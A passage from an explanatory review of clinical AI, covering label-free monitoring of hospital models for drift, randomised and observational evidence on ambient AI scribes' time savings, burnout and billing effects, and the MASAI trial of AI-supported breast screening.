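The study tested feasibility on stored X-rays. Neither tool was updated during the study, and the researchers did not introduce a known fault, so the results can't show how reliably the system would detect a fault. Several of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, which makes the monitoring platform. The input and output results come from only one trust, because the platform kept raw data for only 30 days and the researchers extracted the other trust's data too late. A hospital that wants to investigate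 a slow decline has to pay to store its monitoring data for longer.

### Comparing a model with other models

*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for AI tools that detect brain bleeds on head CT scans. The Ensemble Monitoring Model consists of five AI models with different designs, all trained to detect these bleeds. When the hospital's own tool reads a scan, the five models read it too, and the monitor counts how many agree with the tool, much as a radiologist who is unsure about a scan might ask colleagues for their opinion. The monitor needs only the tool's answer, so it works with commercial products whose inner workings are secret.

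The Stanford team tested it on 2,919 scans, using an FDA-cleared tool as the one to monitor:

| | Tool correct | Tool wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five agreed with the tool | 1,479 | 138 | 91% |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 65% |

Agreement was therefore informative, since the tool was right about 80% of the time overall. But all five models gave the same wrong answer as the tool in 138 of its 592 errors. These were mostly very faint bleeds or scans with features that looked like blood. The paper's accuracy figures imply that 117 of the 138 were bleeds that the tool and all five models missed.

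The team set separate cut-offs for bleeds and clear results so that radiologists would not need to recheck every scan on which one model disagreed. The monitor would flag a reported bleed for extra caution if two or fewer of the five models agreed, and a clear result only if none did. The team then estimated how much accuracy would improve if radiologists corrected the errors among the flagged scans, and how often the monitor would flag a correct result.

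| Share of scans with a bleed | Bleed reported: accuracy gain | Bleed reported: false alarms | No bleed reported: accuracy gain | No bleed reported: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

The monitor is most useful for checking reported bleeds where bleeds are rare, because more of those reports are wrong. Checking clear results is more useful where bleeds are common. At a bleed rate of 5%, close to that among Stanford's outpatients, false alarms on clear results were more than three times the gain. A hospital might reasonably use the monitor for both kinds of result in its emergency department but only for reported bleeds in outpatient clinics.

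The monitor needs no labels in daily use, but the team trained its models on 18,370 labelled scans. In the paper, the benefit of more data levelled off after about 10,000 scans. A later policy brief, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, put that point at about a quarter of the dataset, or roughly 4,600 scans. Each new use, such as detecting lung clots, would need its own training set. The monitor also performed unevenly across sex, age and racial groups.

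So far the team has tested the monitor only on individual scans. They suggest that a hospital could also detect drift by tracking the level of agreement over weeks or months. This seems sensible, but they have not shown how well it works. If a new scanner caused all six models to make the same errors, agreement might not change. The hospital would also have five more models to maintain.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, build the comparison into the hospital's model instead of using separate models. They train its last layer to represent a range of plausible decision rules. Before installation, they draw many of these rules and record the highest rate at which any of them disagrees with the main model. They repeat this on many samples of familiar patients to establish a normal range, and an alarm sounds if disagreement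 on new patients rises above it.

The method tested by Nguyen and colleagues is designed to ignore changes that don't reduce the model's accuracy. They report that in tests that included hospital records and a model predicting death within 14 days, it raised few false alarms for harmless shifts and was competitive with other methods at detecting harmful ones. But it has to be built into the model from the start, so a hospital can't add it to a finished product.

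### The Toronto study

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, ran the largest hospital test of label-free monitoring among these studies, using the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. They trained a model on records up to 2018 to predict whether a patient on a general medical ward would die in hospital within two weeks, then simulated its use in 2019 and 2020. The model used 91 inputs, including laboratory tests, blood transfusions and imaging reports, and updated its prediction every 24 hours.

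The team first altered some data artificially and tested which combination of methods best detected the changes. The best combination compared the model's outputs for two sets of patients using maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical test that measures the distance between two distributions. The team then applied it to real differences between patients and hospitals, and to known events such as changes in laboratory tests.

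The detector found shifts when patients were younger than 65 and when they came from nursing homes or other acute hospitals. It also found a shift when a model trained at community hospitals was used at academic ones, but not the reverse. Moving the model from community to academic hospitals lowered the AUROC by 0.05 among patients aged 65 or older.

Laboratory changes had mixed effects. Two hospitals adopted a more sensitive troponin test in 2015, which could in theory have misled a model, but the detector found no shift. At another hospital, changes in how many BNP and D-dimer tests doctors ordered did produce shifts. (BNP helps to diagnose heart failure, and D-dimer helps to rule out blood clots.) The AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease after these shifts, and by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system after the BNP change. A hospital that watched only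 for new laboratory equipment would have missed these harmful changes in ordering.

The choice of time window can determine whether a shift is detected. The team found no shift when they compared the whole pandemic period with earlier years, but with a rolling 14-day window they found one in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown.

They also tested whether an alarm could trigger an update to the model. This worked better than updating at fixed intervals or leaving the model unchanged during the pandemic. The best version retrained on the previous 60 days of data, while longer periods led the model to overfit and to forget older patterns. The paper reports an average AUROC gain of 0.44 over the unchanged model. A gain that large is hard to accept, though some improvement is more plausible. An AUROC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have had to score at most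 0.56, barely better than chance, but its AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.87 for the diagnostic groups reported elsewhere in the paper.

Detection in this study needed no labels, but retraining the model required knowing which patients had died. The study used only stored records and nobody acted on the predictions, so it could not test what happens when a model is retrained on patients whom its own alerts have helped.

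### Why a shift and a loss of accuracy are different

Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should use separate statistical tests for a change in the data and a loss of performance. For performance, they suggest that a hospital choose the largest drop it will tolerate and test whether the actual drop is bigger. This avoids alarms about differences too small to matter to patients.

A shift can be harmless if the model barely uses the input that changed or is just as accurate for the new patients as for the old. With enough data, a test will also detect real but trivial differences. The same shift can be harmful in one place and not in another. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) simulated a change in the ages of women having mammograms. In one dataset, sensitivity dropped rapidly with only slightly more women aged 80 or over, while in another,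 even large changes in some age groups lowered it only a little.

The more serious limitation is that a model can become harmful without any visible shift in the data. Suppose a new treatment halves the risk of sepsis for every patient, but patients arrive with the same ages, temperatures and blood results as before. The model gives them the same scores, so its predicted risks are now about twice as high as they should be. Other models trained on old data will agree with it as often as before. No method that uses only inputs, outputs and agreement between models can detect the problem, however many patients it covers, so the hospital has to find out what happened to at least some of them.

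Monitoring can also miss changes that affect small groups. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* describes shifts in the mix of subgroups as particularly difficult to detect, partly because hospitals often don't record the characteristic that distinguishes the subgroups. For example, an eye-screening tool might come to be used mainly at clinics with poorer cameras, and nobody would notice if the data didn't include camera quality.

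Label-free checks are best used to decide when and where to spend money on labels. They can run every day at little cost, and an alarm is a good reason to bring an audit forward. A hospital that waits for an alarm before collecting any labels will miss every decline that leaves the inputs and outputs unchanged.

### What to do after an alarm

The right response depends on the cause, so the hospital has to investigate before it changes the model.

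| Finding | Response | New labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| A broken data feed or a changed code | Repair the data | Few or none |
| Risks too high or too low, but patients still in the right order | Recalibrate | Some |
| Patients no longer in the right order | Retrain or replace the model | Many |
| Poor results for one group or machine | Restrict use | Enough to test that group |
| A serious fault with no quick repair | Switch off | None at first |

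Recalibration converts the model's old scores into new ones. A common version works on the log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the model predicts:

**New log-odds = a + b × old log-odds**

An analyst estimates a and b from recent labelled patients. Estimating two numbers takes far fewer labels than retraining a model with dozens of inputs. Feng and colleagues note that simple updates are often highly effective in medicine, where new data accumulate slowly.

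Recalibration keeps patients in the same order as long as b is positive, so it can't improve the AUROC or fully repair a model that has become worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones. The hospital could lower the threshold to bring sensitivity back to 80%, but staff would then get more false alerts. A new threshold can also go out of date. According to *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, setting one from a hospital's past data assumes that new patients will resemble the old ones.

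Retraining can fix a wider range of problems, but it carries more risk. A model retrained on too little data may fit noise, and one retrained only on recent data may perform worse on rare conditions. The hospital also has to validate the model again before using it. With a vendor's model, staff can usually only report the problem and, at most, change the threshold.

Restricting a tool or switching it off takes effect immediately, so either is a good temporary measure while the investigation continues. If an imaging tool fails on one new scanner, the hospital can turn it off for that scanner and keep using it everywhere else. The risk of switching a tool off everywhere depends on what staff would do without it. If nurses have stopped doing a manual check because the model replaced it, the hospital has to restart that check before switching the model off.

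### How Mayo Clinic monitored one model

Mayo Clinic's Control Tower predicts which inpatients need palliative care (care to relieve the symptoms and stress of serious illness). It has run at two hospitals in Rochester, Minnesota, since 2018. Faust, Wilson and colleagues describe two years of monitoring it, up to July 2023, in *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice*.

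The team took six months to build the monitoring platform. Four members then took monthly turns checking it every Monday and Thursday. The Monday check caught problems from the weekend, and the Thursday check left time to fix others before the next weekend. Each check took five to ten minutes if nothing was wrong, which adds up to 9 to 17 hours a year.

The platform showed the past two weeks of risk scores beside those from the training data. It did the same for each of the model's 126 inputs, ranked by their importance to the model, and tracked missing values and the number of predictions each day. Inputs that differed significantly from the training data appeared in red. At the 5% significance level the team used, about six of the 126 would turn red by chance if nothing had changed, so a person had to judge which ones mattered. Team members sometimes disagreed about whether to act on a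 shift of, say, 5%, so they discussed shifts by email before deciding.

Most of the problems they found were unrelated to drift. The paper lists 14 errors between August 2019 and May 2023, including server reboots, an expired certificate and slow overnight database updates. IT staff usually fixed these the same day, but when Mayo furloughed some of them during the pandemic, repairs took up to a week.

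One error did involve the model's inputs. The team noticed that troponin tests were gradually disappearing from the data, although doctors were still ordering them. The hospital had adopted a new laboratory code for the tests that was not linked to the model's existing troponin input. The team linked it, and the model did not need retraining.

A four-colour system showed clinical staff how far to trust the tool. Blue meant that it was working normally, and green that its layout had changed slightly. Yellow meant that it might be performing less well, for instance because the scores were a day old, and that staff should use their judgement. Red meant that they should stop using it until the team had fixed a serious error, such as a missing input.

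The checks took so little time partly because they never measured accuracy. The team had planned to record which patients received palliative care, but other work took priority and they monitored the scores instead. The average predicted probability rose by 0.005% a day, which they considered small. If that means percentage points, the rise would total about 3.7 points over two years. Without outcome data, the team could not tell whether patients' needs had grown or the model had drifted.

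The team later planned automatic email warnings so they could check the platform less often. They also considered letting the model retrain itself continuously, but worried about cases like the troponin code. A model retrained while the tests were missing could have learned to treat their absence as information about the patients.

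## Note-writing tools: time saved and time spent checking

Claims that clinical AI saves staff time rest heavily on ambient scribes. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) estimated that by June 2025, 62.6% of US hospitals using Epic's record software belonged to a health system that had installed or was installing an ambient scribe. Hospitals with stronger finances were more likely to have one.

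An AI scribe can affect how long clinicians spend on notes, how long they work in total, how exhausted they feel, how many patients they see and how much the hospital bills. These outcomes are easy to confuse, and an improvement in one doesn't guarantee an improvement in the others.

### Minutes saved in the trials

Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to one of two AI scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to their usual way of working for two months. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports that Nabla reduced time in notes by 9.5% relative to the control group. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 1.8% to 17.2%. The estimated reduction for DAX was 1.7%, but the interval ran from a 9.4% reduction to a 5.9% increase, so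 the trial could not show whether DAX saved any time.

The physicians used DAX in only 33.5% of visits and Nabla in 29.5%. If Nabla saved time only in the visits where physicians used it, notes for those visits took about a third less time. A hospital that buys a licence for every physician gets the smaller average saving across all visits.

UW Health in Wisconsin gave Abridge's scribe to 66 clinicians in three randomly assigned waves over 24 weeks, and those still waiting served as the comparison group. Afshar and Baumann (2026) report in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* that, with a few extreme readings removed, the scribe reduced time in notes by about 20 minutes per eight-hour day. The clinicians used the scribe for a median of 71% of notes, much more than UCLA's clinicians did. UW Health paid for the licences, and Abridge did not fund the trial.

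In the largest study of 2026, which was not randomised, Rotenstein and colleagues followed 8,581 clinicians at five US academic institutions and compared changes among the 1,809 who adopted an AI scribe with changes among the rest. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* reports that adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours.

| Study | Randomised? | Clinicians | Reduction in time on notes | 95% confidence interval |
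|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA, Nabla | Yes | 238 in three groups | 9.5% | 1.8% to 17.2% |
| UCLA, DAX | Yes | Same trial | 1.7% | -5.9% to 9.4% |
| UW Health, Abridge | Yes | 66 | 20 minutes per 8 hours | 15 to 26 minutes |
| Five academic institutions | No | 8,581 | 16 minutes per 8 hours | 14 to 18 minutes |

*Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* lists another randomised trial, a crossover study of two scribes, which also found shorter note times. But a 2026 meta-analysis, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, rated the evidence on time saved as low-certainty. Its pooled estimate was a reduction of about a quarter of a standard deviation, but the interval included both a large saving and a substantial increase. Most of the studies tested either Abridge or DAX, so they are weak evidence about other products.

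A hospital could reasonably expect an AI scribe to save 15 to 20 minutes a day for clinicians who want one and use it often. It should expect smaller savings per clinician if it gives one to everybody.

### What happens to the saved time

In the study of five institutions, total time in the electronic record fell by 13.4 minutes per eight scheduled hours, slightly less than documentation time fell. Clinicians may have used a little of the time saved on other tasks in the record, though the confidence intervals for the two reductions overlap.

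A clinician who works five eight-hour days would save about 80 minutes a week on notes with an AI scribe. Clinicians who used AI scribes also saw about half an extra patient a week, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time*. Assuming a visit takes 30 minutes, the extra half visit takes 15, which is less than a fifth of the time saved.

AI scribes may not shorten the working day much. At UW Health, they reduced work outside scheduled hours by an estimated 11 minutes or so a day after the researchers excluded extreme readings, and the confidence interval reached zero.

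Most studies measure time from computer logs, which can miss work done away from the record. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, 2026), trained observers instead timed 169 consultations by nine clinicians in Singapore. Documentation took 4.5 minutes per consultation with the scribe and 5.3 without it. Total time per patient was 13.2 minutes with the scribe and 13.7 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Clinicians using the scribe spent 77% of the consultation in eye contact with the patient, up from 70%, which benefits patients but doesn't free any appointments.

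### Burnout

Scribes have had a more consistent effect on burnout than on time. In the UCLA trial, DAX users saved no measurable time, but their work exhaustion fell by 0.32 points relative to the control group, on a scale from 0 to 4. Nabla users' exhaustion fell by 0.23 points, though the interval just included zero.

At UW Health, a combined score for exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points (confidence interval 0.25 to 0.62) on a scale from 1 to 5, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Ambient artificial intelligence effectively reduced work exhaustion among healthcare providers*. Professional fulfilment rose by 0.14 points, but this missed the trial's threshold for statistical significance, which was stricter than usual because the trial had two main outcomes.

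Rebecca Mishuris, senior author of the five-institution study, said that the modest time savings "are unlikely to fully account for changes in burnout". Clinicians may find it less tiring to correct a draft than to write a note from memory, even if it takes as long. But clinicians in the trials knew whether they had a scribe, so some may have reported feeling better because they had a tool they wanted.

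Surveys without a control group report larger improvements. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days, a relative drop of about a quarter. The paper also reports 74% lower odds of burnout, which readers could easily mistake for a 74% fall in the number of burnt-out clinicians.

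*Ambient Documentation Technology in Clinician Experience of Documentation Burden and Burnout* reports that burnout at Mass General Brigham fell from 50.6% to 29.4% in six weeks. More than a third of respondents had used the AI drafts in fewer than a quarter of their visits, so the drafts seem unlikely to explain the whole fall.

### Why other figures are larger

Bruce (2026) reports in *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health* that the technology also cut after-hours work by up to 16.6%. Both figures are best results, not averages. Clinicians can also close charts much sooner without spending much less time on notes. In *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, scribe users closed charts about seven hours sooner than before, but their time in notes fell by only half a minute per appointment.

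When a study compares clinicians only with their own past, the measured saving also includes improvements that would have happened without the scribe. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* describes a study of 3,442 physicians in which scribe users' time in notes fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per visit, a saving of 30 seconds. But time in notes also fell from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes among physicians without a scribe, so the scribe might explain only 12 seconds of the saving.

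Results also depend on who takes part. *Evaluation of an Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation Platform for Clinicians* describes a pilot at Sutter Health in California for which the organisers picked 100 clinicians, including clinical leaders and enthusiasts for medical computing. I.M. Matters (2025) reported on another study, in which only 66 of 181 eligible primary care clinicians volunteered, and the volunteers had more patients on their lists than those who did not. Their after-hours work rose by 32% in the first ten days and was 42% below its starting level by day 50, so the result also depended on when the researchers measured it. The UW Health trial also recruited volunteers, but compared them with other volunteers.

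Some analyses leave out people who rarely use the scribe. The rapid review that covers the 3,442 physicians also describes 19 clinicians who used DAX in more than 60% of their visits. They saved 1.8 minutes per visit, nine times the 12 seconds saved in the larger study. Frequent users may well save that much, but a hospital can't assume the rest of its staff will.

Comparing visits with and without an AI scribe can mislead when doctors choose when to use it. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a study of 8,740 emergency visits in which documentation took 28% less time with a scribe. But doctors used the scribe in only 11% of visits, mostly for less urgent patients who didn't need an interpreter, and notes for those patients may be quicker to write anyway.

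Clinicians' own recollection is another weak measure. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes* covers a large European health system, but its main outcome was how long users remembered spending on documentation, and a large number of notes doesn't make those memories more accurate. Simulations also leave out much of what happens in a working clinic. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a scribe cut documentation time in simulated appointments by 69%, far more than in either randomised trial.

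Reporting errors can inflate a result further. *Ambient artificial intelligence scribes reduce clinician documentation time* (Shroff, 2026) gives the saving in its headline as 16 minutes per encounter, but the study measured 16 minutes per eight scheduled hours. If a clinician sees 16 patients in that time, the headline overstates the saving 16-fold.

### Reading and correcting the drafts

An AI scribe can leave out a symptom, attribute a relative's words to the patient or invent a finding, so the clinician has to check each draft before signing it. UCLA's physicians reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally" with both products. Brady (2026) writes in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* that such mistakes are hard to detect and can lead to medical errors and lawsuits.

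The most detailed evidence on corrections comes from UCI Health in California. Wang and Wang describe how researchers compared AI drafts with the edited notes for 200 real encounters, involving 73 clinicians in 33 specialties. The researchers found 1,804 word-level edits, or about nine per draft. Clinicians changed details of examinations, orders, symptoms, medications and diagnoses. In interviews, clinicians said they corrected transcription errors, omissions and statements that sounded too certain, and added wording needed for billing or legal reasons.

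These edits show that clinicians correct the drafts, but not how long this takes. Changing "left" to "right" takes a second, but noticing the mistake may require reading the whole note. An edit count also gives a style change the same weight as a corrected drug dose. It omits errors the clinician missed, so a draft with no edits may have been either error-free or unread.

Just reading the notes could take longer than the trials suggest. The notes that UW Health later checked by computer had a median of 734 words, which would take about three minutes to read at an assumed 240 words a minute. Clinicians in its trial saw a median of 50 patients a week, so reading every note in full would take about two and a half hours a week. The trial's saving of 20 minutes a day, or 100 minutes over five days, should already allow for time spent reviewing drafts in the record. But the logs don't show whether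 clinicians saved time because the drafts were good or because they skimmed them.

Longer notes also create work for whoever reads them next. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) describes a quality improvement study that found both effects. Studies that measure only the writer's time leave out the extra time a specialist or night doctor spends searching a longer note for one fact.

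AI note-writing tools do not always increase the burden of checking. Wang and Wang also describe a 12-month study in German ophthalmology that compared users of an AI documentation assistant with a control group. The AI users documented more efficiently. Senior physicians continued to review the notes, and the change in the amount of revision did not differ significantly between the groups. The study was not randomised and could have missed a small increase in revision, but it is good evidence against assuming that checking always cancels out the time saved.

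### The template change at UW Health

*A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2025) reports that diagnosis-coding accuracy began to fall when UW Health tried to simplify its notes. This happened during a pilot with 20 clinicians between June and October 2024, before the trial started.

The old note template automatically listed every diagnosis the clinician had entered during the visit, including those attached to prescriptions and test orders. The list reminded clinicians to support each one in the note. The team removed the list when it introduced the scribe, because the AI would write its own assessment and plan.

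The AI's text and the list of billed diagnoses then began to differ. Some diagnoses appeared in the note but not on the list. Others were on the list but had no support in the note, which could lead an insurer to refuse payment. Sometimes a vague code had replaced a specific one. Average accuracy fell from 79% to 35%.

Professional coders found the problem when they reviewed 797 visits by hand. The team restored the list as a self-updating block of text and gave clinicians extra training. Accuracy returned to 80%. A test of the AI model alone would have missed the fault, because the model had not become worse at writing notes.

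The automated monitoring would probably have missed it too. Every two weeks, a program tested for changes in how often clinicians used the scribe, how long they spent in notes and how much they worked outside scheduled hours. Around the template change, time in notes rose by about 26 minutes a day, but the confidence intervals for this and the other two measures included zero. With only 20 clinicians, the program could not distinguish a real change from ordinary variation.

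The coders spent 598 hours on manual review, or about 45 minutes per visit if all of that time went to the 797 visits. UW Health has since produced more than 208,000 notes with the scribe, far too many to check this way.

### Checking text without a single right answer

Reviewers check individual facts in a draft note, such as a dose or a diagnosis, and rate qualities such as thoroughness and clarity. They have no single correct text to compare the draft with, because two good doctors would write different notes about the same visit.

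Hospitals need a record of what people said in order to find factual errors in AI-drafted notes. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, a study at St Vincent's Hospital in Melbourne, kept the transcript, the uncorrected AI draft and the final note for each visit. Comparing the first two shows what the scribe got wrong, and the final note shows whether the doctor fixed it. A hospital that keeps only final notes can't tell whether they are accurate because the scribe made few errors or because doctors corrected them.

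The number of claims reviewed limits what a hospital can conclude about a tool's accuracy. Duke University built a tool called Scout that searches a patient's record and writes an answer with a citation for each claim, so that a clinician can open the source. In *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) report that Scout cut task time by 37.6% in a randomised crossover trial. A manual review of 187 claims found none that were fabricated. That is encouraging, but a true fabrication rate of up to about 1.6% would be compatible with this result. At that rate, about one in seven answers containing ten claims would include a fabrication.

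User edits take almost no effort to collect and cover every note. A sudden rise in edits after an update is a good reason to investigate, but a fall is harder to interpret because either the drafts have improved or clinicians have become less careful. A hospital can find out which by having someone else review a sample of the notes that clinicians left unedited.

A second language model can check far more notes than people can. UW Health used OpenAI's GPT-4o to assign diagnosis codes to notes from 30,468 visits, covering the ten most common diagnoses. On average, 88% of the codes it assigned matched the professional coders' decisions, but it found only 66% of the codes they had assigned. Its compliance scores had a correlation of 0.97 with the coders' scores, which means that the two sets rise and fall together, even if one is consistently lower. The model is therefore better suited to detecting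 a change than to judging whether a particular note is correct.

UW Health also used a language model to score 7,966 randomly chosen notes. The notes averaged 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy, 4.57 for thoroughness and 3.97 for bringing information together. Some notes must have scored below 3.5 for accuracy, because the standard deviation of 0.93 would otherwise be too large for an average of 4.44.

Judging a note took about 6,600 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens. At assumed prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, that is about three cents a note, or roughly $7,000 for all 208,000. But the judge may make the same mistakes as the scribe, especially when a phrase is ambiguous. It also has no access to what a doctor saw during an examination but didn't say aloud. Hospitals still need people to check a sample of the judge's scores, including high ones.

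### When saved hours become saved money

The nursing handover tool in Taiwan saved an estimated 474 to 981 hours a month across three hospitals, at a running cost of $1,871 to $2,464. That is the work of about three to six full-time nurses, assuming each works 160 hours a month. But no hospital could remove three posts, because the saving is spread across many people. If 1,000 nurses shared it and each worked 20 shifts a month, each would gain about 1.5 to 3 minutes a shift.

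The hospitals could recover the running cost by cutting overtime by 125 to 164 hours a month, assuming an overtime rate of $15 an hour. That is between about an eighth and a third of the hours saved. Such a cut could happen if handover notes often keep nurses past the end of their shift, but overtime may not fall at all if nurses write the notes during quiet periods.

UW Health saved money because its AI scribe replaced a service it was paying for. According to Afshar and Baumann, the number of clinicians using virtual scribes (people who write notes remotely) fell from 250 to 35, and spending on these scribes fell by $4.4 million, or about $20,000 for each clinician who stopped using one. These figures leave out the cost of AI licences and support staff, such as the ten-person team that ran an AI scribe at another health system. Hospitals that don't use human scribes would not make this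 saving.

When an AI scribe replaces a human one, clinicians may also have to take back some of the work. In an emergency department pilot by Morey and colleagues, covered in the emergency medicine review, physicians spent 4.3 minutes in an adult patient's notes with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human one. The AI scribe's notes were similar in quality to the human scribe's for adults but worse for children. The pilot involved only 710 visits at one hospital, but it suggests that part of the money saved on scribes could come from using more of clinicians' time.

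### Do scribes raise bills?

US insurers generally pay more for a visit or hospital stay when the record shows it was complex, so a fuller note can bring in more money for the same care. At Providence, a health system based in Washington state, clinicians' relative value units (a measure of the work they bill for) rose immediately after they began using DAX, although they did not see more patients. Healthcare Innovation's *Providence Continues to Measure Impact of Ambient AI on Its Clinicians* interprets this as more services per patient, but the same pattern could arise if clinicians recorded more of what they were already doing.

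In October 2026, the Peterson Health Technology Institute, a non-profit that evaluates digital health products, reported that AI scribes and billing tools were raising healthcare costs. Bruce (2026) reports in *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* that one health system had gained $1,004 a month in revenue per clinician. That is about $12,000 a year, many times what a typical clinician's sessions would cost at Microsoft's price of $0.25 each.

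Extra appointments probably explain little of that gain. If clinicians there saw half an extra patient a week, as in the five-institution study, each extra visit would have to bring in about $460 to account for the gain, well above the usual payment for a routine office visit. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different studies, but it suggests that the average bill per visit rose.

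The insurers' main evidence covers more tools than scribes. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of US health insurers, estimated that more complex coding had added $942 million to its members' costs between 2023 and 2025. *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026) lists scribes, automated coding and AI-assisted documentation among the tools in dispute. About 70% of the added cost came from secondary diagnoses, which are conditions recorded in addition to the main reason for treatment, such as anaemia after major bowel surgery (Bot Mutiny, *BCBSA*, 2026). Software that searches hospital records for billable conditions could add such a diagnosis without a scribe, so the $942 million can't be read as the cost of scribes.

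The association found no corresponding change in treatment and described "a clear disconnect between coding and treatment". The American Hospital Association replied that the analysis lacked the context needed to assess how the tools affect quality, access or spending. Vendors argue that the tools correct years of under-documentation.

Unchanged treatment is consistent with both sides' explanations, so it does not settle the dispute. Total bills would rise and total treatment would stay the same whether hospitals are now billing for anaemia they already treated or for mild anaemia that needs no treatment. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to find out how many patients with newly added diagnoses received treatment for them. They would also need to compare hospitals that adopted the tools with similar hospitals that did not, since coding could have become more complex for other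 reasons.

UW Health's results give some support to the vendors' argument. Professional coders reviewed 6,110 notes, half of them written with the AI scribe, and scored how well each supported the diagnoses on the final bill. Notes written with the scribe averaged 6.87 out of 10, compared with 5.94 for the others. Better support for a diagnosis makes a bill easier to defend, but it doesn't show that the patient needed more care or that the total bill was fair.

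Hospitals gain from higher billing whichever explanation is right, and so do clinicians whose pay depends on the work they bill for. Insurers pay first and can pass the cost on to employers and households through premiums. Patients who owe a percentage of each bill pay part of it directly. If each of a health system's 500 clinicians brought in an extra $1,004 a month, these payers would pay the system about $6 million more a year. Where hospitals receive a fixed budget, fuller notes bring in little or no extra money, so the savings or benefits that justify a scribe's cost have to come from time saved, better care or lower staff turnover.

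## Imaging and patient triage: effects on workload and outcomes

Whether an imaging or triage tool saves work depends largely on what it lets staff stop doing. If AI replaces one radiologist's reading of a scan, the workload falls. If staff do everything they did before and also look at the AI's output, any benefit has to come from better or faster decisions.

### Breast screening with fewer readings

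The strongest evidence that AI can save work without harming patients comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading supported by the AI software Transpara. Transpara scored each examination for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the examinations with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. About 90% of examinations went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

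The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and the two-year follow-up, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
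| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per woman screened. False alarms hardly changed, at 772 with AI and 765 without. The workload fell because a second radiologist no longer read most mammograms.

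The 44% reduction is in the number of readings, not in reading time. Assuming one minute per reading, the 48,444 fewer readings would save about 810 hours, a little under half of one radiologist's working year. If each of the 83 extra recalls took an hour of staff time, they would use up about a tenth of that saving. Jessie Gommers, the follow-up's lead author, suggested to AJMC that radiologists could use the saved time for other clinical tasks, which might shorten waiting times. That depends on whether hospitals have such work ready for them.

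Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, show whether the single reader missed more cancers. Under the trial's standard, their rate could be no more than 20% higher with AI. The rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI-supported reading met the standard, but the trial does not establish that it reduces interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* nevertheless describes the result as "Fewer missed cancer cases". The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), but these differences are also small.

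Fewer missed cancers explain only part of the rise in sensitivity. With AI, radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Randomly chosen groups of this size should have about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the standard group. Chance may account for some of the gap. Most of the rest probably reflects cancers in the standard group that were still undiagnosed after two years. Some of these would have grown, and screening is meant to find those early. Others might never have caused harm, so finding them with AI would lead to unnecessary treatment.

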